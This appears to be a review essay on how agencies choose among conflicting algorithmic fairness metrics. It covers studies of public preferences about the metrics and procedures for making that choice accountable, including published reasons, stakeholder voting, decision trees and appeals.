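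Other researchers have looked for versions of the metrics that do not conflict. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) concludes that calibration by group and equal error rates are compatible. The county example shows how: the score stayed calibrated, and the court equalised the error rates by treating some people with the same score differently, which moved the conflict from the scores to the decisions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning. Any calibrated score meets it, and unlike calibration it can be combined with equal error rates outside trivial cases. It will not satisfy people who require a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% risk in every group.

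These results mean that each agency has to measure how much the metrics conflict in its own decisions. If it finds it can satisfy several metrics by changing a few decisions, it has little reason to argue about them at length, but if it would have to change hundreds, it still has to justify its choice to the people who would lose.

### Whether "political" distinguishes anything

A sceptic could accept everything critics say about metrics and still think the word "political" adds nothing. Bowker and Star find a point of view in every standard, including the format of video cassettes. If cassette formats and bail rules are both political, a county learns nothing about its bail rule from hearing it called political.

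This is a fair complaint about the slogan, but even if every choice is political, some are more political than others. When the county in the earlier example adopted demographic parity, it released 400 people whom it would otherwise have detained. A researcher who changes the metric in a test on old records may affect nobody. A useful claim that a choice of metric is political therefore has to say who gains or loses, who made the decision, and whether the people affected could challenge it.

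The sceptic might also accuse critics of confusing a formula with its use. Hellman recounts that in January 2019 the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that algorithms automate human assumptions, and a writer for the conservative website the Daily Wire mocked the idea that something "driven by math" could be racist. The writer had a point about formulas, because dividing 18 by 50 to get 36% doesn't favour anyone. But a county that refuses to buy any risk score with a false positive rate above 36% is using that result to decide how to treat people.

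A choice can involve values without every answer being equally good. Engineers make a value judgement when they decide how safe a bridge should be, but some bridges are plainly too dangerous. Some fairness metrics are just as plainly unsuitable for certain decisions. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends demographic parity when past decisions were probably prejudiced and people do not agree on what the right decisions would have been, as may happen in hiring. It recommends equal false negative rates when people agree on the facts and the harm comes from missed cases, as in testing for cancer. People can reject equal rates of cancer treatment for two groups with different rates of cancer without putting the policy to a vote, because a hospital that followed it would have to treat healthy people or turn away sick ones.

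Critics can accept that experts can rule out bad answers without giving up their main point, because several reasonable answers may remain, as they do for bail. Critics would be wrong only if they concluded that experts who cannot prove one metric right have nothing useful to contribute.

Finally, a moral question need not be a political one. A woman who decides how high her risk of diabetes must be before she takes a test is making a value judgement about her own time and health, but not a political one. A health service that sets the same cutoff for millions of patients makes that judgement for people who may weigh time and health differently. Hellman calls fairness a contested moral concept. Suppose a philosopher proved that error-rate balance is the right metric for bail. A vendor who then secretly built it into a county's software would have chosen the right metric but given defendants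 and residents no say. The county board would have had the authority to vote for a different metric, even though that metric would have been the wrong one.

The sceptic's objections therefore work against the general claim that metrics are political, but they do not refute the claim that a particular agency used a metric to shift burdens from one group to another without consulting either.

### Whether the metric is the wrong place to look

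Narayanan's 2018 tutorial helped popularise the idea that fairness definitions involve politics, but he now thinks researchers pay too much attention to the definitions. He argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is effectively a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, including the officials, the rules and the chances to appeal. The algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

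Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, and whether it would then be just to jail people before trial because of crimes they might commit. He does not answer the question, but he lists three reasons for doubt. Detention on predicted risk may fail to respect people as responsible agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Jailing many people from one neighbourhood also harms the people who remain there. A court could satisfy every group fairness metric and still face all three objections.

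Evidence from Kentucky suggests that outcomes can depend more on officials than on a score. After the state introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Stevenson, whose study Narayanan quotes, found that the score was no more racially biased than the judges had been. Within the same county, release rates rose similarly for black and white defendants. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, a cause that an audit of the score alone would have missed.

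Hiring software could score every racial group equally and still be useless. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. When German journalists tested a video interview tool called Retorio, digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf gave the same applicant a much higher score. Employers use these tools mostly for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centres, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mainly on people with low incomes, which a metric calculated for one system cannot show.

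Narayanan also thinks that technical language hides a political dispute. In 2016, journalists mapped the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery and found that the share of white residents living inside them was more than double the share of black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. Anyone who wants the company to correct the disparity has to say how much responsibility it bears for a long history of segregation, and researchers can devise a metric to support almost any answer. Narayanan does not deny that the choice is political. He thinks experts have been trying to settle through technical work a dispute that belongs in democratic politics, which for him includes public debate as well as elections.

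The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe argued in 2021 that many fairness metrics forbid unequal treatment of people with equal merit, so they allow inequality that comes from differences in merit. But the decision-maker's goal usually determines what counts as merit. A bank may define it as the likelihood of repaying a loan, which favours people who already have money. Its lending could satisfy the metric and still widen the gap between rich and poor. They proposed also asking how an algorithm changes inequality across the whole population, including within each group, and who has the power to choose its goal.

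The best defence of metrics is their record in finding problems. Narayanan acknowledges that public scrutiny of algorithmic bias has led to changes in several cases. Facebook altered how it delivers some advertisements, Amazon abandoned a CV screener that was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He considers such cases rare and says none would have happened without public scrutiny or legal pressure. He and his co-authors have also defended error rates as a meaningful sign that something may be wrong, though they reject equal error rates as a requirement. He concedes that researchers can't easily test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

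How much a metric matters depends largely on how closely decisions follow the scores. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically offered places to patients above a cutoff, so an error in the score directly deprived sick people of help, and a comparison between groups exposed it. In Kentucky, judges could respond to the scores as they liked, so the scores' statistical properties were a much weaker guide to who went free. The term "category error" fits Kentucky better than the hospital. But Narayanan's question about detention applies even when judges follow every score exactly, and a successful bias audit does not answer it.

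Leaving the matter to democratic politics has its own risks. A majority may be content with a policy that burdens a minority, and Narayanan himself reports that redistribution remains unpopular with the American public. He urges advocates to work on changing public opinion, although some of them reply that marginalised communities have waited long enough. A change in opinion ten years from now won't help someone wrongly detained this year. A county can reasonably use a metric to find and reduce a disparity today while its residents debate whether it should detain people on predicted risk at all.

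## What people choose when they are asked

Several research teams have asked the public which fairness metrics match their views, and the answers conflict. In a 2019 experiment, people's judgements fitted demographic parity better than any other metric tested. In two later studies about loans, nobody made it their first choice. The results probably differ more because of what the researchers showed people than because public opinion changed.

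### Judging algorithms by their flags

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred which fairness metric people prefer from their judgments of examples. They paid about 100 online workers for each of two scenarios, one about predicting crime and one about predicting skin cancer. Each worker compared up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms. For each pair, the worker saw ten people's race, sex and actual outcomes, along with each algorithm's predictions, and picked the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory. Software then calculated which of four metrics best matched the worker's answers: demographic parity, predictive parity, equal false negative rates or equal overall error rates.

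A made-up example shows how a person's answer can reveal which fairness metric they favor. In a group of ten people, three of the five who are black reoffend, as does one of the five who are white.

| | Flagged | Reoffenders missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 2 of 5 black, 2 of 5 white | 1 of 3 black, 0 of 1 white | 0 of 2 black, 1 of 4 white |
| Algorithm 2 | 5 of 5 black, 1 of 5 white | None | 2 of 2 black, 0 of 4 white |

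The researchers only compared equally accurate algorithms, so both algorithms make two mistakes. Someone who cares about demographic parity will call algorithm 2 more discriminatory, because it flags every black person and one white person, while someone who cares about equal false negative rates will say algorithm 1 is.

Demographic parity best fit participants' choices in both scenarios. The researchers had instead predicted, in hypotheses registered before the experiment, that most people would favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. The result held when they explained the other metrics and did the calculations for participants, which partly addresses the concern that people had picked whatever was easiest to count.

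The main weakness is that the software had to assign everyone to one of four metrics. A worker might choose algorithm 2 as the more discriminatory because it wrongly flags two black people and no white ones. ProPublica made the same kind of complaint about COMPAS. But the main experiment had no category for equal false positive rates, so the software would count this answer as support for demographic parity.

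### Choosing from a longer list

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 adults with no background in AI and gave each an hour with an interactive tool. The tool displayed a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, and it explained eight fairness metrics using individual applicants as examples. Participants ranked their top three metrics.

| Metric | What it asks about the loan model | First choices |
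|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Among applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as their type of job, do groups get good ratings equally often? | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would an applicant get the same rating if only her sex, age group or foreign-worker status changed? | 6 |
| Consistency | Do the most similar applicants get the same rating? | 5 |
| Equality of opportunity | Do creditworthy applicants get good ratings equally often in each group? | 1 |
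| Error-rate balance | Are both error rates equal across groups? | 1 |
| Demographic parity | Do groups get good ratings equally often? | 0 |
| Predictive parity | Is a good rating right equally often in each group? | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | Do uncreditworthy applicants get good ratings equally often in each group? | 0 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two people each tied two metrics for first place. Two participants ranked demographic parity third. Nobody ranked it first, but nobody ranked predictive parity first either, and 18 people are too few to rule out a sizeable minority who favour demographic parity. If 15% of the public favoured it, a random sample of 18 would contain no supporters about one time in twenty.

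The most popular choice is also a version of demographic parity, applied separately to people in similar circumstances. One participant, a manager, wanted a comparison with other managers. Srivastava's participants could not have expressed this view, because their screens didn't show anyone's job or savings. A participant who held it might well have looked like a supporter of plain demographic parity.

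The runner-up was counterfactual fairness. In the form participants saw, it changes one trait and leaves everything else about the applicant the same, so a model that never uses the trait passes automatically. The hospital software that predicted costs did not use race, so it would have passed while giving sick black patients too few places. Most of the metric's supporters did not mention this problem, though one participant noticed that switching a trait barely affected the loan model's ratings. Others liked the metric because it seemed objective.

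### What happened when groups negotiated

Luo and colleagues then deliberately grouped people with different preferences into three teams and asked each team to choose a metric that every member could approve. One participant missed the session.

The first team eliminated unpopular metrics by vote until it was split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. In the second team, everyone defended their own top three metrics and nobody changed their mind. A vote then failed because members would accept only a unanimous result. In the third team, two people led a debate, and participation was uneven.

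All three teams ended up combining metrics. Two would start with conditional statistical parity and use individual metrics as a backup, while the third reversed the order. Under the first team's plan, the lender would check counterfactual fairness when someone complained.

This is encouraging evidence that people without training can discuss metrics and reach a compromise. But requiring unanimity makes it tempting to include every member's favourite metric, and no team had to decide, as a real lender would, which applicants would be refused a loan if the metrics conflicted.

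### Different metrics for different traits

In *I think this is fair*, a second study of the same loan data, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) also let people choose which traits to check and invent their own metrics. The 26 people whose answers they analysed made 128 pairings of a trait with a metric. Counterfactual fairness appeared 31 times, custom metrics 28 times and equality of opportunity 20 times, while demographic parity did not appear at all.

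Only six participants kept one metric throughout. Another had no single preferred metric, choosing consistency for credit history, a custom metric for the purpose of the loan, equality of opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for sex. Participants' concerns also went well beyond the traits that discrimination law covers. Fifteen of the 26 wanted to check whether having a registered telephone affected the rating, and some thought it should not be in the data.

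Most of the custom metrics combined existing ones. Several people wanted both counterfactual fairness and equality of opportunity, so that an irrelevant trait would make no difference and creditworthy people would do equally well in every group. These combinations may be impossible to satisfy fully, and the software could not test them.

Participants in both studies generally tolerated only small departures from perfect fairness. In the first, the average limit on a gap between groups was about nine percentage points. Luo's team describe such limits as stricter than the four-fifths rule, but the limits apply to the difference between two groups' rates and the rule applies to their ratio, so a lender could meet the limit and still fail the rule.

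The second study does not independently confirm the first, because the same researchers used the same loan data and similar explanations. The participants were also unusually well educated, with 29 of the 30 people recruited for the second study holding a degree. Four of the 30 defined fairness as judging applicants by their ability to repay, so they cared about what information the model used rather than how its results differed between groups. The researchers describe these four people's views in the paper but left them out of the main analysis, so the totals cover only people willing to judge fairness by outcomes.

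Both studies report a gap between these preferences and expert practice, where demographic parity is common. They compare the preferences with published research, in which ease of calculation and legal requirements influence the choice of metric. No AI experts did the same task. If experts had two hours to consider a loan model and didn't have to build anything, they might choose differently from what they publish. Luo's team, however, cite an earlier study that compared professionals directly and found that data scientists preferred group metrics, while loan specialists focused mainly on individuals.

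### How the question shapes the answer

People may care less about equality between groups when they can see an accepted measure of merit. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 Americans to rate the fairness of scholarship rankings on a six-point scale. Each ranking listed eight students, with awards falling from $8,000 for first place to $1,000 for last. Participants saw every student's grade and group. The groups were either black and white or purple and yellow.

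The researchers built the rankings around two metrics that adapt demographic parity to ranked lists. NDKL (normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence) measures whether each group has its proportional share of the top place, the top two places, the top three and so on, with the most weight on the highest places. ARP (attribute rank parity) compares every student in one group with every student in the other and measures whether each group ranks higher equally often. Participants judged the rankings without seeing either score.

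Participants mostly wanted students ranked by grade. Suppose the four white students have the four highest grades. Ranking by grade then gives them $26,000 in total and the four black students $10,000. This ranking gets the worst possible score on both metrics, NDKL and ARP. Participants rated rankings like it among the fairest, even though the screen showed each group's total. They also tended to prefer rankings that did well on NDKL over those that did well on ARP, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the NDKL rankings being closer to grade order.

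The group labels sometimes mattered too. In one version, six students of one race had higher grades than two students of the other, and the ranking followed the grades. When the six were black, 92% of participants rated the ranking favourably, compared with 70% when the six were white.

The scenario probably encouraged people to think about merit, because it described merit scholarships and grades were the only information about what a student deserved. Some participants asked in their comments for details of students' family circumstances, which might have changed their ratings.

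Where no such measure exists, people can arrive at something like demographic parity on their own. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) ran four focus groups with 13 people whose posts or profiles depend on recommendation algorithms, six of them online content creators and seven dating app users. The participants devised their own metrics instead of choosing from a list. One dancer proposed that average exposure should be within 5% across demographic groups. Two other creators wanted exposure to depend only on the quality of the content, which is closer to conditional statistical parity, though they would first have to agree on what quality means.

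Several dating-app users complained instead that apps showed their profiles to people they had no wish to meet, which wasted their time and sometimes led to abuse. One suggested counting how many incompatible profiles an app shows each user. None of the usual group metrics would detect this problem, since an app could show everyone's profile to the wrong people equally often.

The discussions also exposed a conflict that averaging preferences would not resolve. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which she believed was taking other artists' work and viewers. Another member of her group made art with AI and said a ban would be unfair to him. Some participants doubted the whole exercise. One feared that developers would stop caring once a number looked good, and another feared that an app could meet its target by driving away the people the metric was meant to protect.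 The study had only 13 participants, most of them white women, so it is useful for finding concerns that a fixed list of metrics misses but not for estimating how common they are.

Beliefs about why groups differ can also change people's answers. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed 85 people, most of whom had a technical background, about imaginary cancer detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on race B was right 78%. Participants then rated three systems trained on both races: one that was 88% accurate for everyone, one that was 83% accurate for everyone, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

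When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, people preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed, people gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. This is odd, because 88% accuracy for everyone would improve results for race B without worsening them for race A. Tong's team suggest that people used the original figures as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that the better system was achievable. The preference for keeping the gap was less clear when the race with the better results also had much more training data, which suggests that people considered whether the gap came from the disease or from the data collection.

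Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others for careless or inconsistent answers. The remaining 85 may be more persistent and more comfortable with numbers than most patients.

| Study | Who took part | What they knew about the people being compared | How demographic parity did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | About 100 online workers per scenario | Race, sex and what really happened | Best fit of four metrics |
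| Luo and colleagues (2025) | 18 adults without AI training | Jobs, savings, credit history and other details | Nobody's first choice |
| Luo and colleagues (2026) | 26 adults without AI training | The same kinds of details | Never chosen |
| Alkhathlan and colleagues | 480 American adults | Grades and group | Less popular than ranking by grade |
| Smith and colleagues | 13 creators and dating-app users | Their own experience of the platforms | One creator proposed something similar |

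Background information might explain much of this pattern, because demographic parity did worst where participants had other grounds for comparing people. But Srivastava's participants could see who had reoffended, which should have led them to prefer metrics based on error rates. The wording of the question may have mattered there, since asking which algorithm is "more discriminatory" invites people to compare groups, while asking how fair a scholarship ranking is invites them to look at individual students.

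The stakes and who takes part in a study could also matter. A wrongly flagged defendant may go to jail, while a student placed low in the scholarship ranking loses a few thousand dollars. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness (2019)* recommends that larger studies take account of participants' stakes, experiences, politics and expertise. The studies in the table differ in nearly all of these respects, so comparing them cannot show which matters most. Researchers could find out by giving Luo's full list of metrics to people judging Srivastava's defendants, then varying the wording and the background information separately.

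### Whether people understand the options

A person's preference for a metric means little if they have misunderstood the metric. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers understood fairness metrics. Participants took the same test before and after using a dashboard that reported how fairly an algorithm suggested vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates. The dashboard explained four metrics, including demographic parity and the impact ratio, and combined them into an overall score.

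The median score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%. Even so, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst on a trait they had chosen. The time they spent on the task predicted success, but their test scores did not. The dashboard displayed the worst-off groups prominently, so people could find the right answer without knowing what the metrics measured.

People's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26, where 1 is a perfect match). The ratings correlated more strongly with previous familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). The human resources staff did no better than the job seekers.

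The low scores do not show that people understood less than half of what they needed to choose a metric, because questions involving the dashboard's overall score carried 72% of the marks and questions explicitly about the metrics' definitions carried 16%. Participants also spent only about 17 minutes on the main tasks, online and without a researcher to help. In the second loan study, people spent nearly two hours with a researcher, who concluded from their spoken reasoning that all of them had understood the metrics. But that study did not test their understanding, and nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand.

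One participant in that study chose error-rate balance for foreign workers and said they should get good ratings "at the same rates as people in the native population". This could mean equal rates among creditworthy applicants and equal rates among the rest, which is error-rate balance, or equal rates overall, which is demographic parity. If other participants confused the two, the count of zero for demographic parity understates its support.

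Specialists can also misread fairness metrics. As an example of a possible misunderstanding, Verheyden and colleagues describe someone who thinks a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite". But by their own paper's definition, a low ratio is the warning sign. They recommend briefly checking people's understanding before groups negotiate, because a confident person with the wrong idea could mislead everyone else. This seems sensible for people choosing a formula, but misreading the formula would be a bad reason to ignore someone who knows how a rejection affected her.

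### From preferences to the right metric

In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) criticises Srivastava's team for assuming that people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it. Americans have argued for decades over whether affirmative action is fair, so a single "human" view of fairness may not exist. Combining opinions into one result can hide that disagreement.

Srivastava's team matched a metric to each participant and reported the share who fitted each one, rather than simply averaging people's answers. Cooper's objection applies better to their next claim, that the most appropriate metric for a setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there. If 60 people out of 100 favoured demographic parity, that would not give the other 40 a reason to think they were wrong.

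The method of combining opinions can also affect the result. In the first loan study, counterfactual fairness received more first choices than consistency. But when the researchers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, consistency led by 23 points to 21.

Cooper suggests that the choice might depend more on the community a system affects most. These studies offer little evidence about such communities. Srivastava's team asked online workers about a crime prediction tool without specifically recruiting defendants or victims, and 16 of the 30 people recruited for the second loan study had never applied for a loan. Even a survey of defendants would not settle the moral question. The scholarship study found that race sometimes changed how people judged a ranking by grades. Readers could disagree about whether this is bias or a reasonable response to past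 discrimination, and the ratings cannot resolve that disagreement.

The studies provide good evidence that people disagree about metrics, and some evidence that their preferences differ from common expert practice. Neither finding shows that anyone was silenced. In the loan negotiations, one person had ranked equality of opportunity first and another had ranked error-rate balance first. Neither metric appeared in their teams' final agreements, so someone reading only those agreements wouldn't know that anyone had wanted them. But both people took part in the discussions, and both teams adopted conditional statistical parity, which each of the two had ranked second.

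## Procedures that could make the choice accountable

Surveys can show which metrics people prefer, but they do not give anyone the authority to adopt one. Suppose a county picks a fairness metric for its bail court and a defendant is worse off as a result. She can ask who chose the metric and what gave them the right to choose it before she has reason to accept the outcome. She can also expect published reasons, a hearing for people in her position, and a way to reverse the choice if it turns out badly.

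Skirpan and Gorelick set out an early version of these demands in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*. They hold that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness for the setting where they use it, and give affected people a channel to "actively assent or dissent". They suggest two such channels, a form of due process in which someone can have a result examined, and continuing work with an organised community to settle disputes as they arise.

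Due process helps a person the system has already flagged, while an organised community might get the definition changed for everyone. A county could therefore offer every defendant an appeal without ever reconsidering its metric. Skirpan and Gorelick also leave open what should happen when people dissent. If dissent stops the system, every organised group has a veto, and since each metric burdens somebody, there may be no metric that every group would accept. If officials only have to listen, they can meet the condition without acting on any objection.

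Skirpan and Gorelick want the justification to cover more than the metric. They ask whether it is fair to build a system at all, whether a fair technical approach exists, and whether the results are fair, and they found that researchers had mostly neglected the first question. Their example is Facebook, which classified teenagers by feelings such as being "insecure" or "worthless". Peer-reviewed research had treated predicting mental health from social media as acceptable, yet many users objected when Facebook did it, and equal error rates would not have addressed their objection.

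Not every system needs an elaborate procedure. Skirpan and Gorelick contrast finding tumours in X-rays, where nearly everyone agrees on the goal, with predicting reoffending, where people disagree about what the system should do. Hearings take time and money, so it makes sense to hold them where the goal is disputed.

### Giving reasons to the people who lose

Wong borrows a procedure from health care called "accountability for reasonableness", which has four conditions. Daniels and Sabin developed it for insurers and health authorities that cannot pay for every treatment. People disagree about which patients should come first, and no agreed principle settles the disagreement. Daniels and Sabin therefore ask when a patient who is refused treatment should accept the refusal as legitimate. Wong thinks a choice between fairness metrics has the same structure, because officials have to decide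 even though they cannot satisfy every reasonable claim.

The publicity condition requires the agency to publish its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that the agency must explain in ordinary language who will gain and who will lose, and he considers the choice illegitimate otherwise. In the county example, the name "error-rate balance" does not reveal who would lose. Officials who wanted that metric would have to announce that they planned to jail about 164 low-risk people from group B, roughly nine in ten of whom would not have reoffended.

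Publication alone may not give people much power. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that two common remedies, disclosing how a system works and telling people what would have changed their result, both create new kinds of dependence on experts and officials. A defendant given a table of error rates may need a statistician to tell her whether she has grounds for complaint. If officials tell her instead that a longer stay at her last address would have lowered her score, she learns how to satisfy the rule but not whether the rule is good.

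The relevance condition requires reasons for choosing a metric that "fair-minded" people would accept as relevant. Fair-minded people here are those who want terms they can justify to one another. Officials test this by including a wide range of stakeholders in the discussion. The condition rules out adopting a metric because it makes a vendor's product look good. Critics complain that Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded" and explain it only by comparison with footballers who accept the rules because the rules improve the game.

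Wong prefers a stricter version by the philosopher Badano, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, this means choosing the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. This counts against error-rate balance in the county example, because a defendant with a 10% risk whom the court jails by lot has a very strong complaint. But if the county releases everyone except the high-risk group, the strongest complaint may come from the victim of an assault. Wong concedes that Badano's condition does not settle such conflicts, but it does stop officials from answering a vulnerable person by pointing to overall efficiency. Researchers who favour weighing total costs and benefits would object that overall efficiency is a good reason, so adopting the condition already means rejecting their view.

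The revision and appeals condition requires a way to challenge the decision and reopen it when new evidence appears. It also gives a hearing to people whom officials left out the first time. The last condition requires a public regulator to enforce the other three. New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates the need for enforcement, since it let employers judge whether it applied to them and few published anything.

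Binns proposes a related standard, public reason, which requires officials to justify decisions by principles that citizens share rather than by claims that some could reasonably reject. This would exclude some arguments, but perhaps fewer than one might hope. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, both ProPublica and Northpointe could appeal to the shared principle of treating people equally.

Wong admits that public reasoning favours those who are good at it, and that seeking consensus can suppress real differences. He suggests allowing storytelling and rhetoric as well as formal argument. A more serious limitation is that he assumes some uses of algorithms are permissible and designs his procedure to make them fair, which leaves no obvious place for people who object to the use itself.

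### Letting stakeholders vote

A vote produces a count even when discussion could go on indefinitely. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which people build computer models of their own priorities and the models vote on their behalf. One reason to involve people is that good intentions may not be enough. The paper cites a plan in Boston to set school start times by algorithm. The designers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected, and the city dropped the plan after those people protested.

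Lee's team tested their method with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food to organisations that need it. Sending a donation to a nearby organisation saves the volunteer a long drive, but one farther away may serve people in greater need. Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built models of how they would decide who should get each donation. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which awards points by position. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Staff then receive a recommendation with an explanation.

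In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. But these results come from historical data and one organisation whose stakeholders all wanted the food to reach people. Lee's team also warn that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs it records. Participants might be less willing to trust a joint result in a bail court, where people's interests conflict much more sharply.

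The organisers of a vote must also decide how much each stakeholder group counts. Suppose six volunteers, two recipient organisations and two staff members vote on one donation, with two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. The volunteers rank a nearby pantry first, a shelter second and a distant pantry last, and everyone else ranks them in the opposite order. If each participant counts equally, the nearby pantry wins with 12 points, ahead of the shelter with 10 and the distant pantry with 8. If each of the three groups counts equally, the distant pantry wins with four points, ahead of the shelter with three and the nearby pantry with two.

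Neither weighting is neutral, because counting participants equally favours the largest group, while counting groups equally gives each staff member three times as much influence as a volunteer. Whoever sets the weights can therefore have as much power as someone who picks the outcome. The organisers could put the weights to a vote, but they would first have to choose weights for that vote.

Wong has a different objection to voting, which is that it adds up preferences without any exchange of reasons, so the majority never has to hear how its choice hurts other people. Wong was responding to a 2018 study in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked online participants to vote on which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use, and designed the algorithm accordingly. Lee's participants had to work out their priorities in more detail, but their models still vote without any exchange of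 reasons.

### When every option loses to another

A vote can fail to produce a winner even if everyone accepts the weights. Suppose judges, defendants and residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood have equal weight and rank three metrics like this.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Predictive parity | Error-rate balance | Demographic parity |
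| Defendants | Error-rate balance | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |
| Residents | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | Error-rate balance |

Judges and residents prefer predictive parity to error-rate balance. Judges and defendants prefer error-rate balance to demographic parity. Defendants and residents prefer demographic parity to predictive parity. Whichever metric the county adopts, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. The Borda rule, which awards points by rank, does not settle the choice, because each metric gets three points.

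If the county board holds two rounds of voting, the order decides the result. If the first round is between predictive parity and error-rate balance, predictive parity wins and then loses to demographic parity. If the first round is between error-rate balance and demographic parity, error-rate balance wins and then loses to predictive parity. The metric held back until the final round always wins, so an official who knows the rankings can obtain any of the three results by choosing the order, without miscounting any votes.

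This does not make every vote arbitrary. With three equal groups and three options, a cycle is impossible if there is an option that no group ranks last. Discussion before a vote may reveal such a compromise. In the loan negotiations, for instance, all three teams included conditional statistical parity. A county can also limit manipulation by fixing the list of options, the voting rule, the weights and the order of the rounds before anyone knows how the groups will vote.

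### Written records and selection guides

Bowker and Star end their study of classification with three recommendations for designers, which a county could adapt to fairness metrics. These include recognising that a scheme has to serve several groups at once, and protecting some ambiguity so that it can. A county might therefore require its vendor to report several metrics without making any of them the test of success. But a court still needs a definite cutoff, and a vague standard would let the vendor advertise whichever figure looked best.

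Bowker and Star also recommend keeping people's voices "retrievable", so that later users can find out who made a scheme and whom it affects. For a metric, the record would include the names of the people who chose it, the options they rejected and the objections raised. Finally, Bowker and Star recommend watching for exclusions, especially who ends up in the "other" category. The county could report how many people its audit left out because their group was too small or their records were incomplete. All this takes few resources, but officials who write the record may leave out their opponents.

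Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), who work at the insurer AXA, offer a more structured record in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*. Their "Fairness Compass" is a decision tree in which a project team answers a series of questions to arrive at a metric. These are its main questions about values and evidence.

| Question | Where the answer leads |
|---|---|
| Does a policy call for more equal representation of groups? | If yes, to demographic parity or equal numbers |
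| Should the metric treat the groups' base rates as equal? | If yes, to demographic parity or a conditional version of it |
| Are the recorded outcomes reliable? | If no, to the same family of metrics |
| Does fairness depend more on precision or on recall? | Precision leads to predictive parity or calibration, recall to the error-rate metrics |
| Which errors matter most? | To equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or both |

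Each question contains a value judgement or a disputed claim about the data. Ruf and Detyniecki use reoffending as an example of an outcome whose true value is hard to obtain, since the police may never catch the offender. In such cases they advise against error-rate metrics and recommend ones that ignore recorded outcomes, such as demographic parity. A county that followed this advice would use neither ProPublica's metric nor Northpointe's.

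If the county decided that arrest records were good enough, the next question in the tree would be whether precision (the share of flags that are right) or recall (the share of reoffenders the system finds) matters more. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest, as a general rule, that precision matters more when a flag leads to punishment, which would take the county to predictive parity, the metric Northpointe preferred. Equal false positive rates are on the recall branch, so the county can reach them only by saying that fairness depends more on finding reoffenders. A defendant worried about wrongful flags would naturally choose precision, and the tree would then take her to predictive parity instead of equal false positive rates, the metric that best expresses her complaint.

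Ruf and Detyniecki do not claim that the tree gives the only right answer. Its online version lets a team give a reason for each step and publish the path, which is probably the tree's greatest value for accountability, because an opponent can then point to the exact answer she rejects. But the project team gives the answers, and none of the main questions is about whether to use a predictive system at all.

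### Appeals and outside review

An appeal can correct one defendant's result, but the court will apply the same metric to the next defendant, so people also need a way to challenge the metric. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) argue that accountability laws should give the public adequate standing to sue. They also want people to be able to obtain and contest both an organisation's documentation and the conclusions of whoever reviews it. Without standing, a resident might prove that the county's reasons for choosing a metric were bad and still have her case dismissed. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a ruling that a metric is lawful does not show that it was the best choice.

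In the "power test" that Ragnedda and Ruiu proposed in August 2026, auditors would first find out who set a system's goal, what alternatives those people considered and what would happen without automation. They would then find out who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and whether a public agency could drop its vendor without losing essential data. They would also record who benefits, who is harmed by errors, and how delays, paperwork and appeals burden applicants. Finally, they would check whether affected people can correct their data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy.

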